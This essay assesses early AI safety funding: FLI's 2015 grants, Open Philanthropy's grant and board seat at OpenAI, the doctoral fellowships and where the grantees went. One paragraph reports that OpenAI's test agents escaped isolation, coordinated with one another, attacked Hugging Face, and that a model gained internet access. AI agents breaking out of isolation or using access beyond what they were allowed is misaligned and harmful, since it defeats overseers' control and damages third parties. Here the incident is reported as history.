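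The European code shows the difficulty even in a well-documented case. The AI Act already provided for a code, about 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, and Anderljung was one of several chairs and vice-chairs. If he had been unavailable, the Commission would have appointed someone else, who might have wanted similar rules. ChatGPT also did far more than any research institute to convince governments that they needed an AI policy.

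The early grants plausibly changed who was ready when that happened, which is a better argument for them than any particular sentence in a law. In 2018 Leung admitted that her team had no firm recommendations, but a few years later she was using the knowledge she had gained to help run a government institute. Such expertise takes years to build, and in 2015 very few funders were paying for it.

### Did the money favour one school?

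Critics object that these funders built up a single school of thought, focused mainly on human extinction and other extreme risks from future AI. In 2023 Politico reported that a network funded by Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of many congressional advisers. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions have complained that such money draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

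A good deal of evidence supports the first part of this criticism. Bostrom's centre received 64% of the 2015 money for policy, law and the economy. GovAI operated under the legal umbrella of Effective Ventures, an effective altruism charity, according to GovAI's *Conflict of Interest*. GovAI lists five members of its first advisory board, including Ord, two members of OpenAI's board and an employee of Open Philanthropy. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $770,000 from two other funders with similar interests, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

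The funders can reply that they supported people who disagreed. Berger and Oehlsen cite two studies from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One suggested that language models could help untrained people develop dangerous viruses, and the other found little added risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that challenged its views on AI risk. FLI's smaller grants went to researchers with different concerns, such as financial crashes and arms control. Open Philanthropy was very pleased with the panel's choices and noted their wide range of approaches.

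These replies are convincing about the research's conclusions but less so about its choice of topics. Both virus studies rested on the assumption that catastrophic misuse was the thing to measure. A funder is entitled to choose its subject, and in 2015 almost nobody else was paying for research on extreme risks. The concentration of funding became more worrying as the same network began supplying advisers to governments, because people who share assumptions may overlook the same problems.

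The main line of policy research is *in use*. GovAI and CSET are established institutions, and people from both have helped governments or companies write rules for AI. FLI deserves real credit for GovAI, since its 2015 grant helped Dafoe's first group to form, but Open Philanthropy deserves more. The work on liability, weapons, trading, automated economies and AI races has been *absorbed* into law, arms control, economics and game theory, where it would probably have continued in some form without FLI. Vardi's summit and Wallach's workshops have *ended* and left no lasting organisation.

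## The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. It was trying to influence an AI company from inside, which policy institutes, as outside advisers, could not do. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was more than four times as large as FLI's whole 2015 round and 60 times as large as Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

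### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed giving it $10 million a year to spend as it liked, as the start of a partnership. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

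Open Philanthropy's main argument was that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a laboratory building the technology would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only worked on the risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two laboratories most likely to build it. A close relationship with one of them would be useful in many possible futures, while a particular research project might address the wrong problem. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and offer better careers in it.

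The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right. The company's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei, who had advised it on the 2015 round, and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisers about the grant but did not say which ones. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good information about the people he was backing but made it harder for him to judge them impartially.

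### How large the grant was

According to OpenAI (2024), its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22% of all donations. The grant equalled only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's backers had announced in 2015, but most of that money never arrived. Musk, the largest backer, testified that he had given roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, so one year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of its costs.

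The grant came at a useful time. In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. When the others refused, he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, testified that this left it very close to running out of money, according to The Mendocino Voice. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors.

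Yet Brockman wrote in his private notes that November that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection isn't neutral. The notes suggest that the grant helped OpenAI through an awkward period but wasn't the main reason it moved quickly.

### From a nonprofit to a company

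Karnofsky's influence was first seriously tested within six months. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, though he had made no firm commitment. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. The message, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, is a second-hand report of Karnofsky's views, but Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats it as evidence that Open Philanthropy was unhappy.

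Even $100 million would not have been enough for long, since OpenAI's leaders thought they would eventually need $10 billion. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that rich people had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investments. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Vinod Khosla invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026).

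The new structure was a compromise between raising capital and keeping the original mission. Karnofsky was on the board throughout and may have helped keep the nonprofit in control, but he didn't prevent the change.

The partnership then lost the people it depended on. Dario and Daniela Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues from OpenAI. Christiano left soon afterwards to start a research nonprofit. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had disclosed Karnofsky's relationship with Daniela. They had since married, and he gave up his board seat in 2021 because she was helping to run a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who worked at CSET, joined the board the same year, which preserved some of the connection.

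### When the board used its power

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, according to *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026). *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) notes that people also cited concerns about AI safety. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two of the other directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

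The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. They also had money at stake. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, points out that OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's original employees into the for-profit company, which gave them an interest in its success and left hardly anyone to stand up for the nonprofit.

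### OpenAI's safety record since then

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

That autumn OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and reportedly promised investors that it would change its structure within two years. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cites reports that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about $37.5 billion. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control. OpenAI also promised in its announcement to write into the new company's charter that its mission must always guide safety decisions.

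OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* values the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and calls it one of the best-resourced charities ever. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that private investors gained more than $250 billion at the expense of the nonprofit, which had been entitled to most of the company's future profits. Both could be right, since a charity can be extremely rich and still have given up more than it kept. For safety, the board's willingness to use its power matters more than the nonprofit's wealth. Olson writes that the new directors are pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors, and sees little chance that they will fire another chief executive.

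Musk, who had given OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy had, sued to enforce a promise he believed its leaders had made to him. According to Fortune (2026), the court had to decide whether their messages with him had created a formal charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The case therefore did not clarify what OpenAI's leaders owed its early donors.

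Problems with OpenAI's most capable systems became public later that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. It now prepares evidence-based arguments that its systems are safe and reviews each model before using it more widely. These commitments are substantial, but OpenAI made them five years after Karnofsky left, so it is hard to credit the grant with them.

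### Influence at a formative time

Supporters of the grant can point to how small OpenAI was when Karnofsky joined. After Musk left the board in February 2018, its only members were Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman (OpenAI, 2018). Two months later, OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2. Its safety team, which developed RLHF, was among the strongest anywhere.

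Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall. He thought it had set important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so someone could approve of the grant while doubting that OpenAI was good for the world.

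Later in 2023, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, joined an online debate about the grant. He wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He gave no examples and said there might be legal limits on what people could share publicly.

Supporters of the grant can argue that the events of November 2023 showed the directors had real power. A board of ordinary investors would never have dismissed the head of such a successful company, and for a few days many observers thought Altman might not return. On this view, the directors used their power badly, but that is weak evidence about whether it was wise to seek it.

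### Legitimacy, talent and the race

Benjamin Hoffman raised the main objection within weeks of the grant, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that $30 million was too little for OpenAI to care about, so the benefit to OpenAI must have been Open Philanthropy's endorsement. People looking for ways to reduce the risks from AI would see that a respected funder supported OpenAI and conclude that OpenAI was helping.

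Some readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Others suggested that $30 million might matter after all, because pledges were not money in the bank. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be expanding an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk. OpenAI's later figures support his critics about the money, since the grant made up 22% of all donations. That makes his objection about risk more important than his first.

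The endorsement may have mattered more than the money if it brought in skilled people. One supporter of the grant guessed in the 2023 debate that people worried about AI risk had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, but thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. Nobody has measured either effect. But these people helped build OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT set off a race among much larger companies, and some of them later founded another competitor.

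Critics also argue that the outcome was predictable. When a company might earn enormous profits, its investors and staff have strong reasons to remove any obstacle, and one director with no shares and no staff has little power to stop them. The $30 million could also have paid for about 200 research projects of the average size in FLI's 2015 round. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2015 round had already funded all the proposals its panel judged strongest, so the field might not have had 200 more good projects in 2017.

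### What would have happened without the grant?

The evidence is good enough to conclude that OpenAI would have survived and succeeded without the grant, contrary to the strongest claim against it. OpenAI was more than a year old and had several rich backers. When Musk stopped paying, others provided money, and investors were eager to buy shares two years later. Moskovitz thought there was essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought that with less money it would probably have created its for-profit company sooner, and he hoped that Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed AI progress, if it had any effect.

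Moskovitz was defending a grant made with his own money, and one of his arguments is weak. He suggested OpenAI could have drawn on the original $1 billion of pledges, but Musk's payments had stopped by then, and the nonprofit never raised more than a fraction of that sum.

It is harder to tell whether the grant sped up OpenAI's research. A critic in the debate compared such research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. By that analogy, OpenAI would have had a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough with $105 million, its funding without the grant, and a 74% chance with $135 million, its funding with it. If OpenAI could easily have raised the $30 million elsewhere, the grant made no difference to its chances. That seems likely given how much investors offered in 2019, but the lack of a grant could also have caused a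 delay of a few months.

No available evidence shows how OpenAI would have behaved without Karnofsky. Board discussions are private, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever talked about the dangers of AI before he arrived. They might have written the same charter and kept the nonprofit in control anyway. Even if Karnofsky's effect were known, people would disagree about its value. One participant in the debate would not have accepted 0.1% faster AI progress in exchange for making OpenAI 5% more focused on safety, but said a decent counterargument could change their mind.

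### How to judge a bet on a company

A research grant can succeed even if its recipient later changes direction. Anyone can still use influence functions, for example, whatever happens at Stanford. A board seat is valuable only while the director can change what the company does, and it matters most when safety would cost the company money. The grant also strengthens the company, so a failed attempt at influence can do more harm than a failed research project, which usually only wastes money. The grant should therefore be judged by whether the donor's influence lasted through a serious conflict of interests and did enough good to outweigh the help the grant gave the company.

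Open Philanthropy set itself a similar test in 2017. At the end of the three years, it planned to ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. It has not published an answer. Berger and Oehlsen do not mention the grant, one of the largest early ones, in their 2025 account of Open Philanthropy's early work on AI.

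The grant failed the first part of the test. Karnofsky could not keep OpenAI a nonprofit, his seat lasted about four years, and the directors who most shared his concerns lost their seats when they challenged the chief executive. A better contract, such as one that let Open Philanthropy name his successor, might have helped. But Open Philanthropy's financial leverage would have shrunk anyway. Its $30 million was 22% of the nonprofit's donations but less than 0.5% of the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in 2024 alone. The second part has no clear answer because nobody outside the board knows how much good Karnofsky did there.

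Karnofsky still believes in working from inside AI companies, and has joined Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* reports his view that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might copy and by trying out policies that governments could later require. An employee can help with this work without controlling the company, so the failure at OpenAI is only limited evidence against this approach.

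Open Philanthropy's attempt to govern OpenAI through the grant has *ended*. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for seeing in 2017 how important OpenAI would become, and some blame for lending its reputation to a company it could not hold to its mission. It deserves no credit for RLHF, because Christiano and Amodei were already at OpenAI and published the method only three months after the grant.

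## Workshops, fellowships and what grantees did next

Open Philanthropy lost its seat at OpenAI when Karnofsky left, but researchers keep their training and interests when they change jobs. Field-building grants depend on this, because they pay to draw people and institutions into a subject instead of buying particular results. The first competition funded a few courses and meetings, and from 2018 Open Philanthropy funded whole doctorates.

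### Courses for students

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches methods of clear thinking, received $111,757. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces CFAR's plan for a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students, at about $2,500 per student. CFAR argued that even very intelligent people have biases that distort their judgment about AI, and that practice can reduce these biases. It also promised to keep in touch with the students afterwards.

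Another $88,050 went to a summer programme for exceptionally gifted school students, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, led the project. According to the Future of Life Institute, many of the classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, two would cover AI's effects on society, and students would learn how to choose a career that did a lot of good. Any results would take years to appear, since a 17-year-old who attended in 2016 might only now be finishing a doctorate.

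FLI's list of funded workshops includes neither programme, so it has no attendance figures for them. In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought both grants were likely to be valuable. It had by then made its own grants to both organisations.

Most of the evidence on results comes from CFAR. CFAR (2017) scored how much its programmes had increased each participant's expected impact on the world, from 0.1 for a small increase to 10 for a very large one. Its AI programmes, including one for machine learning researchers, produced about 3.3 times as much improvement as its ordinary workshops. But people who already belonged to the surrounding community also improved more, so some of the difference is probably due to who attended. CFAR also had a reason to score generously, since it was assessing its own programmes.

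CFAR also describes how Jessica Taylor, who later proposed the quantilizer, decided at a workshop to join MIRI. She estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined otherwise. FLI's grant was not responsible for this, because she was already writing for MIRI in 2015. But if the 2016 workshop had affected just one student as much, FLI would have paid between $224,000 and $1.1 million per additional researcher.

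### Meetings between researchers

Steinhardt also helped organise a one-day workshop on reliable machine learning in New York on 23 June 2016, as part of a leading academic conference. Four of its six organisers had led FLI projects. In his call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would cope with new or hostile inputs. Participants discussed how to resist attacks on training data, make learning systems avoid large risks, and guarantee that a learned strategy obeys a written rule.

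A participant's report to FLI described a research community that was "coalescing nicely". A second workshop, held that December at another major conference, had 29 papers, according to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on both of Russell's game papers, joined the organisers. The workshops let students publish safety research where other machine learning researchers would see it, which matters to anyone who needs an academic job. Open Philanthropy judged that the first workshop had helped the field grow.

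MIRI's colloquium series was longer and more informal, with 17 talks and four weekend workshops over 22 days in May and June 2016. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports over 50 attendees from 25 institutions, with an average of 15 present each day. At least seven of the speakers led FLI projects, including Russell, Dietterich, Ermon and Christiano. Attendees liked the series but wanted more structure, and MIRI planned to make future events shorter and more focused.

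The busiest workshop was on how to specify what people want. Some participants began building small test environments for learning agents, some of which tested whether an agent would accept interruption. In 2017 DeepMind released a set of simple worlds for testing agents on similar problems. Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Viktoriya Krakovna, who helped create them, had attended the colloquium workshops. The colloquium may have encouraged the project, but all three were already working on safety.

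Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, attended three of the four workshops and later joined MIRI. MIRI also recruited one full-time and two part-time researchers from a summer school it ran with CFAR in 2015. The field had only a few dozen full-time researchers, so each recruit made a noticeable difference.

### Five classes of doctoral students

In 2018 Open Philanthropy started a fellowship that supported machine learning students for up to five years. Applicants needed academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in AI's long-term effects, but they didn't have to propose a safety project. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), fellows had a broad mandate to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. They also met once or twice a year.

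| Class | Fellows | Total support | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The five classes cost about $8.7 million, more than all of FLI's 2015 awards. More than 180 people applied in 2018, more than 175 in 2019 and 397 in 2021. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows in 2021 but published profiles of five, so about one in 80 to 100 applicants succeeded that year, compared with one in eight in FLI's first round.

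The 2018, 2019 and 2021 classes had 20 fellows in total. About 13 of their profiles mention research on reliability, fairness, interpretability or learning what people value. At least five fellows had a doctoral adviser who had led an FLI project: two had Josh Tenenbaum, and one each had Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon and Steinhardt. The early grants had supported professors who were now training the next group of researchers, but these professors would have had excellent students without the grants.

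Several fellows later became professors, including Lydia Liu at Princeton, Chris Maddison at Toronto and Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon, who continued to study robustness. Collin Burns joined OpenAI and led a 2023 study of whether a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one. Jesse Mu went to Anthropic, and Julius Adebayo co-founded a company that builds models people can interpret.

Others made AI more powerful. Noam Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped develop its reasoning models. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Jared Quincy Davis founded a company that rents out computing power for AI.

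Open Philanthropy could have foreseen some of this. Brown had already built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Gomez had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, and his 2019 Open Philanthropy profile described research on scaling neural networks "towards trillions of parameters". Through the fellowship, Open Philanthropy was betting that talented people who cared about AI's long-term effects would do good wherever they worked, which is hard to test.

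### Twenty-two researchers, ten years later

The table covers all 22 people who led one of FLI's technical projects in 2015, including the projects on ethics and explanations. This is a fairer test of the grants than naming only the most successful recipients, which can make any programme look good. The table sorts people by their most recent well-documented work. For a few, that work dates from 2023 or earlier, so the table may miss some recent moves.

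| Main later work | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | Christiano, Evans, Herd, Ramana Kumar, Russell | 5 (23%) |
| AI ethics or cooperation, mostly new to them around 2015 | Conitzer, Rossi, Weller | 3 (14%) |
| Subjects they had studied before the grant | Aiken, Dietterich, Li, Platzer, Rubinstein, Weld, Ziebart | 7 (32%) |
| More capable AI or commercial uses of it | Ermon, Liang, Ouyang, Steunebrink, Veloso | 5 (23%) |
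| Left AI research, or little recent public work | Fallenstein, Sotala | 2 (9%) |

The share still working on safety is 23% if safety means preventing disasters from advanced AI. It is 55% if the definition also covers the three researchers in ethics and cooperation and the four in the third row whose older subjects concern reliability (Dietterich, Platzer, Rubinstein and Ziebart). FLI would probably have accepted the broader definition in 2015, since it funded all seven.

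Christiano has had the most influence on safety, though the project FLI gave him $50,000 for had few direct results. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The center's evaluation team became METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026.

Owain Evans has changed subjects as the technology changed, moving from procrastination to factored cognition and then to language models. His website lists, among his work, a test of whether models give truthful answers and a study of how well they can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. If FLI had held him to his 2015 proposal, he would not have studied the systems that now matter most.

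Long Ouyang is harder to classify. His 2015 project was about programs that take a user's request too literally. He then joined OpenAI and became first author of the InstructGPT paper, which addressed much the same problem in language models. That work made models easier to direct and much more profitable, so he could reasonably be in the first row of the table.

Liang is another mixed case. He founded a Stanford centre that tests leading language models and publishes the results, and he co-founded Together AI, which sells computing power for training and running such models. Moving both him and Ouyang to the first row would raise the narrow safety share to 32% and cut the capabilities share to 14%.

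FLI funded Ermon twice, but he is best known for making AI more capable. In 2019 he and his student Yang Song developed a method that became one of the foundations of modern image generators. He also helped to invent a widely used way of speeding up transformers, and he co-founded Inception, which sells language models. He co-authored the paper on direct preference optimisation, which simplified training on human judgments and contributed to both safety and products.

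Seth Herd's career was the most surprising. None of the publications FLI selected came from his project, and he continued in neuroscience until the end of 2022, then began working full time on alignment. Reviewers would have judged the grant a failure after three or even five years. The delay was so long that the grant may not have influenced his decision.

Steinhardt is outside the sample because his grant was for education. Adding him because he later did well would defeat the purpose of the sampling rule. He is an associate professor at Berkeley and, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. He previously worked at OpenAI.

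### People or projects?

The case for funding people rather than projects is that nobody in 2015 knew which problems would matter. Christiano, Evans and Ouyang all did their most influential work on kinds of language models that did not exist when they applied. Funding capable people lets them change direction when the technology changes, instead of holding them to a proposal. They also train others, as Liang and Steinhardt have done.

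Open Philanthropy calculated that many of FLI's project grants paid about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one doctoral student to cost. That is too little to build a laboratory but enough to give someone time to think about a new problem.

However, able people often succeed whether or not a particular funder supports them. Most fellows had excellent records before they applied, and the professors had permanent jobs. After the first round, Open Philanthropy became more worried that some researchers had relabelled work they would have done anyway, which fits the seven people in the third row. It also thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who were fairly likely to pursue similar projects without the money.

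Funders who support people also give up control over what those people work on. A few students with unrestricted fellowships spent five years making AI more powerful. Some of the best value in the 2015 round came from projects with a definite product, such as the AI Impacts survey and the work on influence functions, which trace a model's predictions to its training data.

Comparing the fellows with the finalists who narrowly missed out would help show whether the fellowships affected careers. If both groups had similar careers, the fellowships probably changed little. Neither funder appears to have published such a comparison, although Open Philanthropy had hundreds of rejected applicants it could have tracked.

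Five of the 22 researchers (Russell, Evans, Christiano, Fallenstein and Sotala) had already made the risks of advanced AI a central concern before the grants began. Three of the five still work mainly on those risks, compared with two of the other 17. The sample is small, but earlier commitment seems to predict later safety work better than general talent does. This is a problem for funders, because the people most likely to stay in the field are also those most likely to have worked in it without a grant.

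The record supports giving small, flexible grants to people who, like Christiano in 2015, already care about the problem and lack a secure job. There is much less evidence that paying brilliant machine learning researchers will turn them into safety researchers. The record also doesn't show that funding people worked better overall than funding projects.

Training programmes and fellowships are now a normal way into AI safety, and several organisations run them. Workshops on reliable machine learning have become a regular part of AI conferences. FLI deserves clear credit for helping to start those workshops and a little for the careers of its younger grantees. Open Philanthropy deserves more credit for the fellowships, but some of its money also helped to train people who made AI more powerful.

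## How well the funders could pick, and how much credit the grants deserve

In April 2017, a year and a half after the first FLI grants began, Open Philanthropy published an assessment of how good the projects from the 2015 round looked so far and which of them its own $1,186,000 had made possible. The assessment was not independent. Daniel Dewey, who supplied the main judgments of the projects, had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication.

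### What Open Philanthropy thought in 2017

Open Philanthropy put most of the 37 projects into five groups:

| Grants | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Good enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Unlikely to have interested it, and some would probably have gone ahead anyway |
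| 8 to people or groups in the effective altruism community | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway |
| 2 to CFAR and its summer programme for school students | Likely to be valuable |

These groups add up to 29 projects, so eight apparently belonged to none of them. Open Philanthropy was clearly enthusiastic about the first 13, roughly a third of the round. It had little confidence in these judgments because it had not studied the projects in depth.

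It named almost none of the projects because it wanted to give rough impressions of the whole round without unfairly damaging any project's reputation. This protected the researchers, but it also prevents anyone from checking most of the judgments. Open Philanthropy had disclosed more in its 2016 review of MIRI, which identified the papers and described how reviewers had received them.

The assessment also came too early. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* counts 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. The papers on influence functions, Certigrad and the AI Impacts survey all came out in 2017, so the count missed three of the round's best results.

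### What the extra money bought

About eight of the 37 projects had ranked too low to win a grant until Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its contribution comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average for the round's research projects. Based on their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy thought that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

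The grantees wrote those reports themselves, which weakens the evidence that projects near the bottom of the list did well. Open Philanthropy also gave no comparable figures for the higher-ranked projects, so nobody can tell whether the panel's ranking predicted how well projects would do. FLI might also have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other budgets.

Open Philanthropy also influenced the choice of projects through its technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who joined the review panel. At the end of the first stage he argued for 11 proposals, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed those ten would have been eliminated without his support. The panel funded four of them and rejected at least four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. About half of all finalists won grants, so the ten did nearly as well as the rest. Ten cases are too few to prove much, and Amodei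 may have argued for the same proposals again, but the result suggests that the first-stage reviewers were not very reliable at telling stronger proposals from weaker ones.

Howie Lempel, who managed the grant for Open Philanthropy, helped redesign about ten project budgets. He thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure they justified his time. The round also drew attention to AI safety and made it more respectable, but Open Philanthropy took little credit for this because FLI would have held the competition anyway.

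Some of the wider effects may not have come from the grants. For example, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell encouraged the agency to use language like FLI's in one of its calls for research. FLI could have published the letter without giving anyone a grant.

### The early favourites, eleven years later

A better test comes from August 2015, when Open Philanthropy named seven projects as examples of approaches that it found promising or useful.

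| Project leader | What Open Philanthropy liked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manuela Veloso | Making AI reasoning transparent | Robots described their routes, but the method did not work for neural networks |
| Thomas Dietterich | Coping with unfamiliar situations | Anomaly detection became an ordinary academic subject |
| Stefano Ermon | Estimating uncertainty | The methods joined general research on probability |
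| Katja Grace | Forecasting | The project produced the field's most widely quoted surveys |
| Stuart Russell | Learning human values | Assistance games produced useful assistants only from 2025 |
| Owain Evans | Learning human values | The experiments stayed small, and Evans changed subject |
| Paul Christiano | Learning human values | RLHF spread through the industry, but nothing shows that the grant paid for it |

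Open Philanthropy chose its subjects well. Developers in 2026 still need to know how a model reaches its answers, whether it can tell when it is wrong, and how to train it on what people want. But of the seven grants, only Grace's deserves much of the credit for a major success. The list also omits Percy Liang, whose group produced influence functions, and Bostrom's policy centre, which helped GovAI form. Open Philanthropy offered these projects as examples, so leaving someone out was not a rejection. Even so, it was evidently much easier to recognise an important problem than the project that would make progress on it.

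Two of the unnamed groups from 2017 can be guessed. Seven grants went to policy, law and the economy. Bostrom's centre was probably not among the six policy projects that failed to interest Open Philanthropy, which gave his institute £1.6 million that same year. If the six were the other policy grants, Open Philanthropy judged well, since none of them led to a lasting institution.

The eight grants to effective altruists probably included Grace's and Bostrom's, since Open Philanthropy's 2015 disclosures mention two proposals from MIRI, which hosted Grace's project, and five applicants with ties to Bostrom's institute. If so, two of the round's clearest successes came from people who Open Philanthropy thought might well have done similar work without FLI. Their success would then be good evidence that the panel could recognise able people, but weaker evidence that the work depended on its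 money.

Open Philanthropy did better at judging how soon the research might matter. Its 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 "felt very bold at the time", according to Berger and Oehlsen, who now consider it accurate or even conservative. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median forecast of June 2033 for AGI. A single event can't prove a 10% forecast right, but the estimate gave Open Philanthropy a good reason to start early. But the 2015 round included relatively little work on deep learning, the technology that made an early date plausible.

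### How the process put off good applicants

FLI may have been partly responsible for the shortage of deep learning projects. Open Philanthropy reproduces an email in which FLI told finalists to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a still higher rate for $100,000 ones. FLI urged them to do whatever they could to reduce their budgets.

FLI had two arguments for making small grants. Universities could take no more than 15% of a grant for overheads, so $250,000 from FLI would pay for as much research as a much larger federal grant. Researchers who did well with a small grant could also apply to FLI for more, which it hoped to offer soon. The second argument turned out to be weak, because FLI's next competition came three years later with a narrower theme, and only two of the 2015 project leaders won again.

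Many of the projects ended up with about $60,000 a year. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because the long second-stage proposal was a lot of work for a modest sum. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the stages. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but thought budget pressure might partly explain both the withdrawals and the lack of deep learning. This is plausible, since a small grant is least attractive to researchers with many other offers, and companies were competing hard for deep learning experts in 2015.

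Low budgets may also have encouraged researchers to relabel old work as safety research. Open Philanthropy was worried about this by 2017. With $60,000 a year, a professor can't easily hire a student to start work on a new subject, but can extend an existing project.

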